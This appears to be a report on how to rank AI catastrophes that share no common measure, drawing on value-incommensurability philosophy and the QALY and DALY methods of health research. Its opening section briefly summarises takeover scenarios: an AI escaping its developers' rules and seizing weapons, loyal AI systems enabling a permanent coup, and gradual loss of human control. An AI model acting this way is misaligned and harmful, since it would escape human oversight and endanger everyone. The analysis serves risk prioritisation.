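# How to rank different kinds of AI catastrophe when they share no common measure

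## The catastrophes to be compared and what ranking them requires

Advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale in several ways. It could cause human extinction, or help a small group rule everyone else permanently. People could use it to create enormous numbers of artificial minds that suffer. It could also leave billions of people slightly worse off without ruining anyone's life. Governments, charities and AI companies have limited money and staff for preventing these outcomes, and any way of dividing those resources implies a view about which outcomes are worse. Health economists face a similar task when they compare deaths with disabilities, and moral philosophers have long argued over how to weigh many small losses against a few large ones. Neither group has an agreed unit that covers all four AI outcomes.

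Better forecasts would not remove the difficulty. Two people could agree on exactly what a dictatorship would be like and how long it would last, and still disagree about whether extinction would be worse. A third person might hold that neither is worse but that they are not equally bad, a relation philosophers call incommensurability.

### Four kinds of outcome

*Extinction* means that no humans remain alive. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, describes one way AI could cause it: a system gains the ability to destroy humanity, starts to act outside the rules its developers gave it, takes control of weapons of mass destruction and kills everyone by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that many other things would also have to go wrong. Humans live in scattered places and varied conditions, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented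 disaster. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war does not explain that.

*Permanent oppression* could come about by a different route, if AI freed a ruler from needing other people's cooperation. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could remove that check. In its scenario, a head of state pushes for military robots that obey him personally, uses them to seize power, and then replaces even his own supporters with loyal AI systems, so that strikes and civil disobedience lose their force. If his country leads the world in AI, he may be able to extend his control to other countries. AI systems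 that keep pursuing his goals could maintain the regime indefinitely. Such a takeover would be a case of lock-in, an event after which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent.

Humanity could also lose control gradually, without a coup. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back, perhaps while remaining materially prosperous.

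*Mass suffering* is the subject of research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. The most discussed way AI could cause it involves digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. If such minds are possible, companies could copy them cheaply and put them to work, and the minds might suffer in training or in use without anyone recognising it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), 67 researchers and forecasters estimated how fast the numbers could grow, under the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that it would take ten years from then for all digital minds together to have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a trillion humans. The mean was about 500 years, even leaving out those who answered "never", because a minority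 expected far slower growth.

These answers concern the capacity for welfare, which includes happiness. Participants disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, but leaned slightly towards positive. The survey is therefore better evidence for how large an s-risk could be than for the suffering itself. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take digital minds seriously.

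*Diffuse harm* is a loss that is small for each person but spread over many people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two processes that could produce it. AI-generated content makes it harder to tell truth from fiction, and people who rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves lose some of their ability to do it. Neither process requires any single system to misbehave. The paper focuses mainly on where such processes might lead if they continue, but the losses could also stay small for each person. Billions of people would then be a little more confused and a little less skilled, without any identifiable disaster.

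### What "existential catastrophe" covers

Researchers already group extinction with some of the other outcomes under the term "existential catastrophe", which means either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The most-cited version of this definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which divides these catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is badly and irreparably flawed, and the later ruin of a future that had looked good. Bostrom describes the last three as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction and does not rank the four. His definition does not require a catastrophe to be bad all things considered, so he allows that some extinctions might be relatively benign on some theories of value.

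In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys ways to define the term precisely. The simplest definition counts only premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually whatever happens. That leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, which researchers who worry about extinction also worry about for similar reasons.

A second approach is to count an event as a catastrophe if it actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living under a new dictatorship then could not be sure that a catastrophe had occurred, because the regime might still fall.

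A third approach uses humanity's "potential". If potential means the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves potential untouched, which is hard to accept. Greaves argues that the sensible reading of "potential" leads back to expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. Her own definition uses expected value directly. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

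V − V_C > α × (V − V_X)

and if the loss is permanent. V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C its expected value if C happens, and V_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The number α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. V_C reflects what the event would cause and leaves out what it would merely reveal, so that the discovery of a dictatorship's secret permanence is terrible news without being a second catastrophe.

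The inequality sets a threshold but does not rank the outcomes that pass it. With α at 50%, a dictatorship that destroys 60% of the future's expected value qualifies, and so does one that destroys 95%. Immediate painless extinction destroys exactly 100%, because losses are measured against it. A permanent future of torment could destroy more than 100% and would receive the same label. This scale depends on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves makes openly and some moral views reject.

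An outcome outside the class can also be as bad as one inside it. Greaves imagines a sadist who, within this century, creates and tortures more people than anyone expects to live after the year 2200. Life then returns to normal, but the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. She considers excluding this case by limiting the class to permanent catastrophes, on the ground that nothing like it is a realistic concern. That is a fair reason to draw the boundary there, but we cannot tell which of two outcomes is worse just by checking which one is in the class.

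### Badness, likelihood and what effort can change

Discussions of priorities often run together how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much an extra unit of effort would change its likelihood. They have separate answers. For someone deciding where to spend money, the connection between them is

value of effort = change in probability × badness

where badness is the gap in value between the outcome and what would happen without it. The probability of the outcome does not appear in the formula by itself. It limits how large a change is possible, since nobody can remove more probability than there is.

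Suppose one catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and another has a 1% chance, and the first would be five times as bad. A million dollars could lower the chance of the first by 0.001 percentage points or the chance of the second by 0.01 percentage points. The money would do twice as much good if spent on the second, even though the second is less likely and less bad.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It gives two reasons why work on s-risks might still achieve more: few people work on the problem, so the best opportunities may remain open, and avoiding the worst futures may be easier than making AI reliably do what people intend. The Center presents this argument as uncertain. The suffering would be just as bad if either reason were wrong.

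The formula covers efforts that change the probability of one outcome. Some decisions also change how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two effects:

gain = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action being considered, and b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money. Forethought's example is a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but would be more authoritarian, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K_b is 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government makes things worse by 4% of the future's value. Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, to maximise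 the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still recommend the world government.

The arithmetic is simple because Forethought stipulated the 5%. A real government would have to work out such a figure, which means measuring lost freedom and lost existence on one scale. The equation also sets the value of every existential catastrophe at zero, so it does not distinguish an empty future from a tormented one.

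### What kind of ranking the formula needs

An *ordinal* ranking only puts outcomes in order from better to worse. A *cardinal* ranking also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For example, the step from a normal future to extinction might be, say, ten times the step from a normal future to dictatorship. Comparing gaps this way doesn't require a scale with a natural zero. Zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, but a rise of 20 degrees is still twice a rise of 10.

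Knowing the order of catastrophes by badness is sometimes enough to choose which to work on. If extinction is worse than a diffuse harm, and the same money would cut the probability of extinction by at least as much as it would cut the probability of the diffuse harm, the money should go to preventing extinction. The order may not be enough when the worse outcome is also harder to influence. Someone who knows only that extinction is worse cannot choose between lowering its probability by one in a million and lowering the probability of the diffuse harm by one in ten. For that choice, the formula requires a cardinal measure of how much worse extinction is.

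A ranking can also be complete or partial. In a *complete* ranking, for any two outcomes, either one is better or both are equally good. A *partial* ranking leaves some pairs unordered. For instance, people could agree that a long dictatorship is worse than an otherwise identical short one, and that both are worse than freedom, without reaching a verdict on whether the long dictatorship is worse than extinction.

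A ranking is complete if it puts every catastrophe in order, even if it has no numbers. Precise measurement doesn't guarantee completeness, because someone might measure exactly how much worse one dictatorship is than another and still have no way to compare either with the suffering of digital minds.

### A worked example

The rest of this report tests methods and moral views on four scenarios, E, O, S and D. Their figures are stipulated to make the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

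The unit is the good life-year, which is one year of a good human life and has a value of 1. A year that is no better or worse than not existing has a value of 0. Without a catastrophe, eight billion people are alive at any time, each person alive today lives another 40 years, humanity lasts another million years, and every human life-year is worth 1.

| Scenario | Who bears the loss | For how long | What happens to each year |
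|---|---|---|---|
| E, extinction | Everyone alive now; nobody lives after them | The whole million years | No human life-years, where each would have been worth 1 |
| O, oppression | Everyone who lives under a global dictatorship | The whole million years | Worth 0.7 instead of 1 |
| S, suffering | A trillion digital minds, while human life goes on as before | A century | Worth −1 for each mind |
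| D, diffuse harm | Everyone alive now | 40 years | Worth 0.99 instead of 1 |

In scenario E everyone dies painlessly. Akova separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that leads to it, which depends on factors such as how much people suffer and whether they consented. The process alone can make one extinction much worse than another. Because scenario E involves no pain, the main thing left to assess is the loss of life and of everything that would have come later.

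The dictatorship in scenario O is mild by the standards of this literature, since a year at 0.7 is still well worth living. If the value of the future is the value of the life-years in it, scenario O destroys 30% of that value. This is below both thresholds that Greaves suggests, so scenario O would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it lasts as long as humanity does. Scenario S would fail the test of permanence, because the suffering stops after a century. Of the four scenarios, only E is clearly an existential catastrophe.

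Scenario S also rests on a strong assumption about measurement. A value of −1 means that a year of a digital mind's suffering is exactly as bad as a good human year is good. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants questioned whether anyone can compare human and digital welfare even roughly, and whether it is legitimate to add up welfare across individuals. The scenario assumes without argument that the comparison is possible, and leaves open whether the addition is legitimate.

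In scenario D everyone loses the same 1%. In the real world, an average loss of 1% could mean that a small number of lives were ruined while billions of people lost nothing, which would be a different kind of harm.

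## What it means for two catastrophes to be incommensurable

Scenarios E, O, S and D put every loss on one scale by stipulation. Many philosophers doubt that any such scale exists for outcomes as different as extinction and oppression. Some also doubt that the two outcomes can be ranked at all. The term "incommensurability" can mean the lack of a common scale, the lack of any ranking, or several other things.

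### Ideas that share the name

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers expresses how the diagonal of a square compares with its side, even though the diagonal is obviously longer. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang similarly calls two things incommensurable if no scale of units measures the value of both. Such things can still be ranked. Giving a bonus to Oxfam can be morally better than spending it on a car, even if no unit measures the moral value of both.

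The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the word in a stronger sense, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows Raz, and "incommensurable" has his meaning from here on. A funder without a common unit may still be able to rank catastrophes from least bad to worst. But if extinction and oppression are incommensurable in Raz's sense, the funder can't rank those two at all.

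The philosopher James Griffin listed two further ideas under the same name. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. "Lexical priority" between harms means trumping. Two values are *discontinuous* if a large enough amount of one outranks any amount of the other, but smaller amounts do not. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates the difference with limbs and chocolate. It is trumping if the use of even a little finger outranks any quantity of chocolate, and discontinuity if the use of a big toe does but lesser abilities do not. Both ideas give a definite ranking, so neither is incommensurability in Raz's sense.

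Ignorance can also look like incommensurability. People may be unable to say which of two dictatorships would be worse because nobody knows which would last longer, but a better forecast would let them compare the two.

Finally, some comparisons fail because the question does not apply. Chang's example is whether the number four is tastier than beauty. She calls such pairs *noncomparable* and argues that every comparison has to be made in some respect. Extinction and oppression are noncomparable in how happy the survivors are, since extinction has no survivors. They are easy to compare by number of deaths, but the dispute is over how bad they are overall.

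### The small-improvement argument

Raz's best-known example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument built on it has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical career.

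The two original careers are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one, including the higher-paid legal career, which contradicts premise 3. By premise 1, neither original career is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 depend on a judgement about trade-offs, which *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) sets out before criticising. Each career is better in some ways, and nothing seems to determine how much security a given amount of artistic satisfaction is worth. A small rise in salary doesn't change that, so whatever makes premise 1 plausible also makes premise 3 plausible.

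### One year less of oppression

Scenario O is too mild for a parallel argument, since it keeps 70% of the future's value and extinction keeps none. Take instead a harsher global dictatorship that also lasts the whole million years, and suppose people disagree about whether a typical life under it is worth living. The premises become:

1. Neither this dictatorship nor extinction is worse than the other.
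2. The dictatorship would be less bad if it ended a year early and people spent the last year in freedom.
3. The shortened dictatorship is still not less bad than extinction.

If all three are true, extinction and the dictatorship are not equally bad, and shortening the oppression by a year does not settle which to prefer.

Someone who measures everything in good life-years will reject this argument. If each year under the dictatorship is worth exactly 0, the dictatorship leaves the future with no value, just as extinction does. A final year of freedom for eight billion people then adds eight billion good life-years, which is enough to settle the comparison, and even one day would be enough. The argument convinces only those who find it hard to believe that a person with no verdict on a million years of tyranny would suddenly have one at 999,999.

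Another view is that no single figure is correct. Suppose every figure from −0.2 to 0.3 is a defensible value for a year under the dictatorship. At −0.2 the dictatorship is worse than extinction, and at 0.3 it is better. Both results stay the same if a final year of freedom is added, because that raises the average value of a year by only about one millionth. A large enough improvement would settle the comparison. If freedom lasted more than a sixth of the time, or about 167,000 years, the dictatorship would be better than extinction on every figure in the range.

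Philosophers disagree about why small improvements fail to settle such cases. There are four main explanations.

### Hidden facts

Epistemicism is the view that either one catastrophe is worse or the two are exactly equally bad, but we do not know which. If so, either premise 1 or premise 3 is false, although it may be impossible to find out which. This view keeps the ranking complete and requires only the plausible assumption that people are ignorant about value.

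But nobody can say what the missing fact would be. Perfect forecasts would not supply it, and Andersson and Herlitz remark in *Value Incommensurability* that studying such options harder or asking experts doesn't help either. The fact would have to be the exact weight of freedom against existence, which would imply an exact length, perhaps to the day, at which the dictatorship becomes worse than extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that comparisons like this are imprecise in themselves, and that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

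An epistemicist can answer that an unknowable boundary, though odd, is possible. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the boundary exists.

### Vagueness

"Bald" has borderline cases, in which counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald. John Broome, a moral philosopher and former economist, thinks that "better" and "worse" have borderline cases of the same kind, and that incommensurability consists only of such cases.

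Broome explains vagueness with *sharpenings*, the precise meanings someone could give a vague word without misusing it. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In the comparison above, each figure from −0.2 to 0.3 can serve as a sharpening of "worse". On each one, the dictatorship is worse than extinction, less bad, or exactly as bad. So one of the three relations definitely holds, but it is indefinite which one.

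For years Broome's main argument relied on what he named the *collapsing principle*. Applied to badness, it reads:

If X is definitely not worse than Y, and Y is not definitely not worse than X, then Y is definitely worse than X.

Imagine a row of dictatorships from mild to atrocious, and compare each with extinction. The mild ones are definitely less bad than extinction, and the atrocious ones are definitely worse. Suppose some in the middle are definitely neither worse than extinction, nor less bad, nor equally bad. This middle zone presumably has no sharp edge, so near its atrocious end there is a dictatorship that is a borderline case of "worse than extinction", while extinction is definitely not worse than it. The collapsing principle implies that this dictatorship is definitely worse than extinction, so it cannot be a borderline case. If edges are always blurred, the middle zone therefore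 cannot exist, and the comparisons in the middle can only be vague.

The idea behind the collapsing principle is that even the slightest asymmetry between two things is enough to make one better than the other. Luke Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and is otherwise indifferent to size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better, so it must be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely *not* large. Elson concludes that the principle is either false or empty, because it avoids contradiction only if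 there are no borderline cases to apply it to.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome now accepts the counterexample, but he replies that Elson's preference is highly contrived and that the principle may well hold in ordinary cases. Chang raises the more general problem that the image of tipping scales is persuasive only for things that share a common unit of measurement. The dispute here is partly about whether extinction and oppression share one, so Broome can't take the principle for granted.

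Broome has another argument that does not use the principle. As the dictatorships in the row get harsher, the case for calling each one worse than extinction seems to get steadily stronger. Vagueness explains this, because each successive dictatorship is worse than extinction on more of the sharpenings. In a zone where definitely neither is worse, nothing about the comparison would seem to change from one dictatorship to the next. This counts in favour of vagueness but does not exclude other views. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructs a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends Broome's conclusion without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what puzzles people about these cases.

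I think a different objection is harder for the vagueness view to answer. When it is vague whether a man is bald, people can agree on a cut-off without losing anything. But if a government adopted an official cut-off for "worse than extinction", citizens could still sensibly ask whether it was the right one.

### Incomparability

Raz concludes from the small-improvement argument that neither option is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of value connects them. He also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons, and that someone who would name a price for leaving their spouse for a month is not capable of real companionship. Chang answers that people who refuse such offers usually think friendship or marriage is worth *more* than money, which is a ranking. Likewise, someone who is outraged at the idea of trading human survival for economic growth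 usually thinks survival is worth more.

The most systematic objection to incomparability comes from the study of language. Dorr and colleagues argue that all comparative expressions are complete, meaning that if two things have any place in an ordering of goodness, badness or health, one of them is at least as good, bad or healthy as the other. They start from inferences that sound valid to almost everyone, such as that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. By the same reasoning, if extinction isn't as bad as permanent oppression, then permanent oppression is worse. If the two were incomparable, this inference would fail, because its premise would be true and its conclusion false.

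Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. The principle can be applied to a series of dictatorships that differ only in length, each a day longer than the one before. The shortest are not terrible and the longest are, so at some point a dictatorship that is not terrible is followed by one that is. Believers in incomparability should expect some other outcome to be incomparable with both of these dictatorships, as the musical career is with both versions of the legal one. But if that outcome is terrible, Strong Monotonicity makes it worse than the shorter dictatorship, and if it is not terrible, the longer dictatorship is worse than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

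Incomparability would therefore have to disappear at exactly the point where "terrible" begins to apply, and again at "very terrible" and "extremely terrible". Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, since the trade-offs are just as difficult there as elsewhere. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that incomparability is possible.

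The linguistic evidence helps show what "worse" means in ordinary speech, but it does less to settle what a funder should do. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can stipulate an incomplete relation, as logicians do when they call one theory "stronger" than another only if it entails the other. A funder could similarly call one catastrophe "worse" than another only if it is worse on every weighting the funder considers defensible. Some pairs would then be unordered, whatever "worse" means in ordinary English.

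### Parity

Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three usual relations holds in these cases, but she thinks a fourth one does. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. We can still compare them, and Chang says that they are *on a par*.

Chang's *chaining argument* is meant to show that pairs such as Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. It starts with Talentlessi, a very bad painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and continues through a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, up to Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. If the small-improvement argument has excluded "better", "worse" and "equally good",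 some fourth relation must hold between them.

The same steps lead from a short dictatorship to a permanent one. Extinction is clearly worse than a global dictatorship that lasts one day. If adding a day never makes the two incomparable, extinction is also comparable with a dictatorship that lasts a million years.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, attacks the claim about small changes. He scores two careers on salary and working environment. Career A gets 10 and 5, and career B gets 5 and 10. Chang's method starts with a poor version of A that scores 1 and 5, which is obviously worse than B, and raises its salary point by point until it matches A. Once the salary passes 5, each career is better in one respect, and someone comparing them has to weigh salary against working environment for the first time. The small changes have therefore introduced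 the difficulty that makes people doubt comparability.

Chang restricts her claim to comparisons that involve a trade-off from the start. Boot replies that the easy cases may then be easy only because one side of the trade-off is negligible. The catastrophes illustrate his point. We can judge extinction worse than a day of dictatorship without deciding how much freedom is worth compared with existence, because one day's loss of freedom is too small to matter. We can't disregard the loss of freedom if the dictatorship lasts a million years.

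Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. These criticisms leave parity possible but remove its main support.

Parity would also affect how to model the comparison. A range such as −0.2 to 0.3 suits the vagueness view, but in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

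### What each account implies for choice

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. One would reduce the probability of extinction, and the other would reduce the probability of the harsh dictatorship by the same amount.

If there are hidden facts about which catastrophe is worse, one project is probably the right choice and the foundation may pick the wrong one. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *Consequences of comparability* that there is almost always a single thing we ought to do. Hidden facts would also give the foundation a reason to fund more moral inquiry, if inquiry has any chance of revealing them.

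On the vagueness view, it may be indeterminate which project the foundation ought to choose. Andersson and Herlitz describe a permissive rule, proposed by Broome, under which an option is a rational choice if it is at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening. Under this rule, the foundation could rationally choose either project.

Theorists of incomparability disagree about how it affects choice. Chang holds that a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, so if the catastrophes were truly incomparable, no choice between the projects could be justified. Raz thinks reasoning can eliminate the bad options, after which the chooser's will decides among the rest.

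If the catastrophes are on a par, Chang allows the foundation to choose either project. It can also commit to one and so create a reason to stay with it. Boot argues that this is no real advantage over Raz's view, because on both views neither option is worse, either is permissible, and no reason favours one over the other. If he is right, the foundation can act without first deciding whether parity exists. But a series of individually permissible choices can still leave it worse off than when it began, so it will need a further rule for decisions over time.

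### Why "hard to compare" does not mean "equally bad"

A board that cannot decide which of two catastrophes is worse does not have grounds to judge them equally bad, because that is a much more precise judgement. If they were equally bad, any difference in what the projects achieve would settle the choice between them.

Suppose one project would cut the probability of extinction by 0.011 percentage points, and the other would cut the probability of the dictatorship by 0.010. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the extinction project is better by a tenth. But if each year of a free future is worth 1, extinction loses 1 per year, and defensible figures for the dictatorship's loss range from 0.7 to 1.2. Multiplying these losses by the changes in probability gives 0.011 for the extinction project and between 0.007 and 0.012 for the other, so the extra tenth does not settle which project is better.

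Treating the catastrophes as equal would also suggest that it doesn't matter which project the board picks. As Boot points out, indifference makes sense between options that are the same in every relevant way. A world without people differs in relevant ways from one where people have no freedom.

### Verdicts that do not need a complete ranking

The board can still get clear answers from the same range of figures in many cases. If the extinction project cut the probability by 0.013 points, it would be better on every figure in the range. If it cut the probability by only 0.006 points, it would be worse on every figure. The board lacks a clear answer only when the project would be better on some figures and worse on others.

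Comparisons within one kind of catastrophe are often easier still. A year under dictatorship is worth less than a year of freedom whichever value from −0.2 to 0.3 we give it. A regime that oppresses eight billion people is therefore worse than one that treats ten million people the same way and leaves everyone else free.

We can also clearly rank very different outcomes when one is much better than the other. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, compares achieving a lifetime's goal with eating a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, although no unit measures how much more. Extinction is worse than a one-year dictatorship in the same way, so it is also worse than anything less bad than that dictatorship, such as a six-month one.

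## How health research gives illness and disability a number

Health economists have worked for about fifty years on a smaller version of the same problem. A health ministry with a fixed budget may have to choose between a vaccine that prevents deaths and a treatment that relieves back pain. No natural unit measures both benefits, so economists give each state of health a number and multiply it by the time people spend in that state. The good life-year in the worked example is the same type of unit, and many objections to the health measures apply to it too.

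### QALYs and DALYs

A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer, less healthy life. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain how to count them. Each state of health has a weight, from 1 for full health down to 0 for being dead, and the total is

QALYs = (years in state A × weight of A) + (years in state B × weight of B) + …

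Some states have negative weights, because people consider them worse than being dead. Someone who lives ten more years at a weight of 0.8 has 8 QALYs. A treatment that gives that person twelve years at 0.9 instead raises the total to 10.8, a gain of 2.8 QALYs.

QALYs measure the health people have, while *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs, measure the health they lose. The scale therefore runs the other way: a *disability weight* is 0 for full health and 1 for a loss as great as death. The formula has two parts:

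DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost equal the number of deaths multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. For a lasting condition, years lived with disability in a given year equal the number of people who have it multiplied by its disability weight.

Suppose an epidemic kills ten people who could each have expected to live another 40 years, and leaves 1,000 people blind. The deaths account for 400 lost years of life. With a disability weight of 0.187 for blindness, the survivors lose 187 healthy years in the first year, so the total for that year is 587 DALYs. If nobody recovers or dies, blindness adds another 187 in the following year.

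The World Bank introduced the DALY in 1993. Its main use is in the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates. In the latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023.

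### Four kinds of question

The weights come from surveys, and researchers have used several kinds of question to obtain them.

In a *standard gamble*, respondents choose between living in some state of health for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them. If a respondent would accept up to a 20% risk of death to be cured of blindness, the QALY weight of blindness is 0.8.

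A *time trade-off* replaces the risk with a shorter life. A respondent who finds ten years of blindness exactly as good as eight years of sight also gives blindness a weight of 0.8.

In a *person trade-off*, respondents compare programmes that help other people. One programme might extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year, and another might do the same for a larger number of blind people. If the two seem equally valuable when the second helps 1,250 people, the weight is again 0.8.

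*Paired comparison* is much simpler. Respondents read descriptions of two people and say which one is healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart in severity the two health states probably are. With enough answers, statisticians can estimate the distances between all the states, but they need another kind of question to place death on the scale.

The first three methods often give different weights for the same condition. The philosopher Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, explains that the answers to each also reflect attitudes that have little to do with the condition. Answers to a standard gamble depend on how people feel about risk, and answers to a time trade-off depend on how they feel about duration and about the near and distant future. Answers to a person trade-off reflect views about how to distribute benefits between people. The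 health economist Erik Nord considers this an advantage of person trade-offs, since governments use QALYs to distribute resources.

The same complication would arise with catastrophes. Researchers could ask how large a chance of human extinction someone would accept to escape a global dictatorship that was otherwise certain. Someone who named a very small chance might find the dictatorship tolerable, or might dislike gambling with everyone's lives.

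### Assumptions behind multiplying quality by time

Multiplying a weight by a number of years is only a good summary of what people prefer under certain conditions. Turner and colleagues list the main ones:

- People judge uncertain prospects by the value of each possible result and its probability, as expected utility theory requires.
- The weight of a state doesn't depend on how long someone stays in it.
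- People would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, however long they have left.
- For a given state of health, people care only about the expected length of life. A certain extra year is exactly as good as a 50% chance of two extra years.

Adding up QALYs across a population also requires assuming that a QALY is worth the same whoever receives it. This is a moral judgement that facts about individual preferences cannot establish.

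The assumption about expected length of life is the easiest to test, so researchers have tested it the most. People consistently violate it, which may partly explain why standard gambles and time trade-offs disagree. Economists have developed versions of the QALY that drop some of the assumptions. The DALY has no comparable derivation from a theory of preference.

These conditions matter more when the periods are very long. In Scenario O, every year of the dictatorship has a value of 0.7, from the first to the millionth. The early years might be worse because people remember freedom, or the later years might be worse because nobody has any hope left. A single weight can still serve as an average, but a survey about one year of oppression would not measure it.

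### The expert panel of 1996

For the first DALY estimates in 1993, public health experts sorted conditions into six classes of disability and gave each class a weight. The revision published in 1996 used person trade-offs. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of health professionals, mostly from high-income countries, used this method to evaluate 22 "indicator conditions" and then placed the remaining conditions by analogy. The results covered 483 consequences of 131 diseases and injuries.

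In one form of the question, the panel compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a disabling condition. Many critics objected to asking this at all, and others objected that a few professionals were deciding for the world. The panel was made up of professionals because they knew many conditions and could compare them, whereas a patient usually knows one very well.

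### The 2010 study

For the 2010 round, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the general public instead. The household surveys covered 13,902 adults, interviewed face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered a web survey. In Bangladesh 43% of respondents had no schooling, while 93% of the web respondents had some higher education.

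The main question was "who is healthier?" Each household respondent answered it for 15 pairs of imaginary people, each described in at most 35 plain words. A computer chose the pairs at random from 108 health states that could realistically last a lifetime. Different versions of the web survey extended the comparisons to all 220 states in the study. The researchers analysed 379,492 answers together to estimate how far apart the states were in health.

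To compare these distances with death, one version of the web survey asked respondents to compare the benefits of health programmes that saved lives with those of programmes that prevented illness. If preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, for example, the condition has a disability weight of 0.2. The researchers collected such answers for 30 states and used them to place all 220 on the scale from 0 to 1.

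Acute schizophrenia received the highest weight, 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. Most of the 220 conditions were at the mild end, and 58 had weights below 0.05. Someone would have to live with one of those 58 for more than twenty years for the harm to equal the loss of one year of life.

The researchers also compared each survey's results with those of all the surveys combined. The correlation, which would be 1 if the results lined up perfectly, was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This comparison is somewhat biased towards agreement because the combined data include each survey's own answers. Comparing the web survey directly with the Tanzanian survey, whose respondents had the lowest average education, avoids that problem and still gives a correlation of 0.89. People in very different circumstances evidently have similar ideas of who is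 healthier.

These correlations do not show that people agree on how bad disability is compared with death. Only web respondents, a self-selected and highly educated group, answered the questions about health programmes. Salomon and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. That kind of agreement is more relevant to putting extinction and oppression on one scale.

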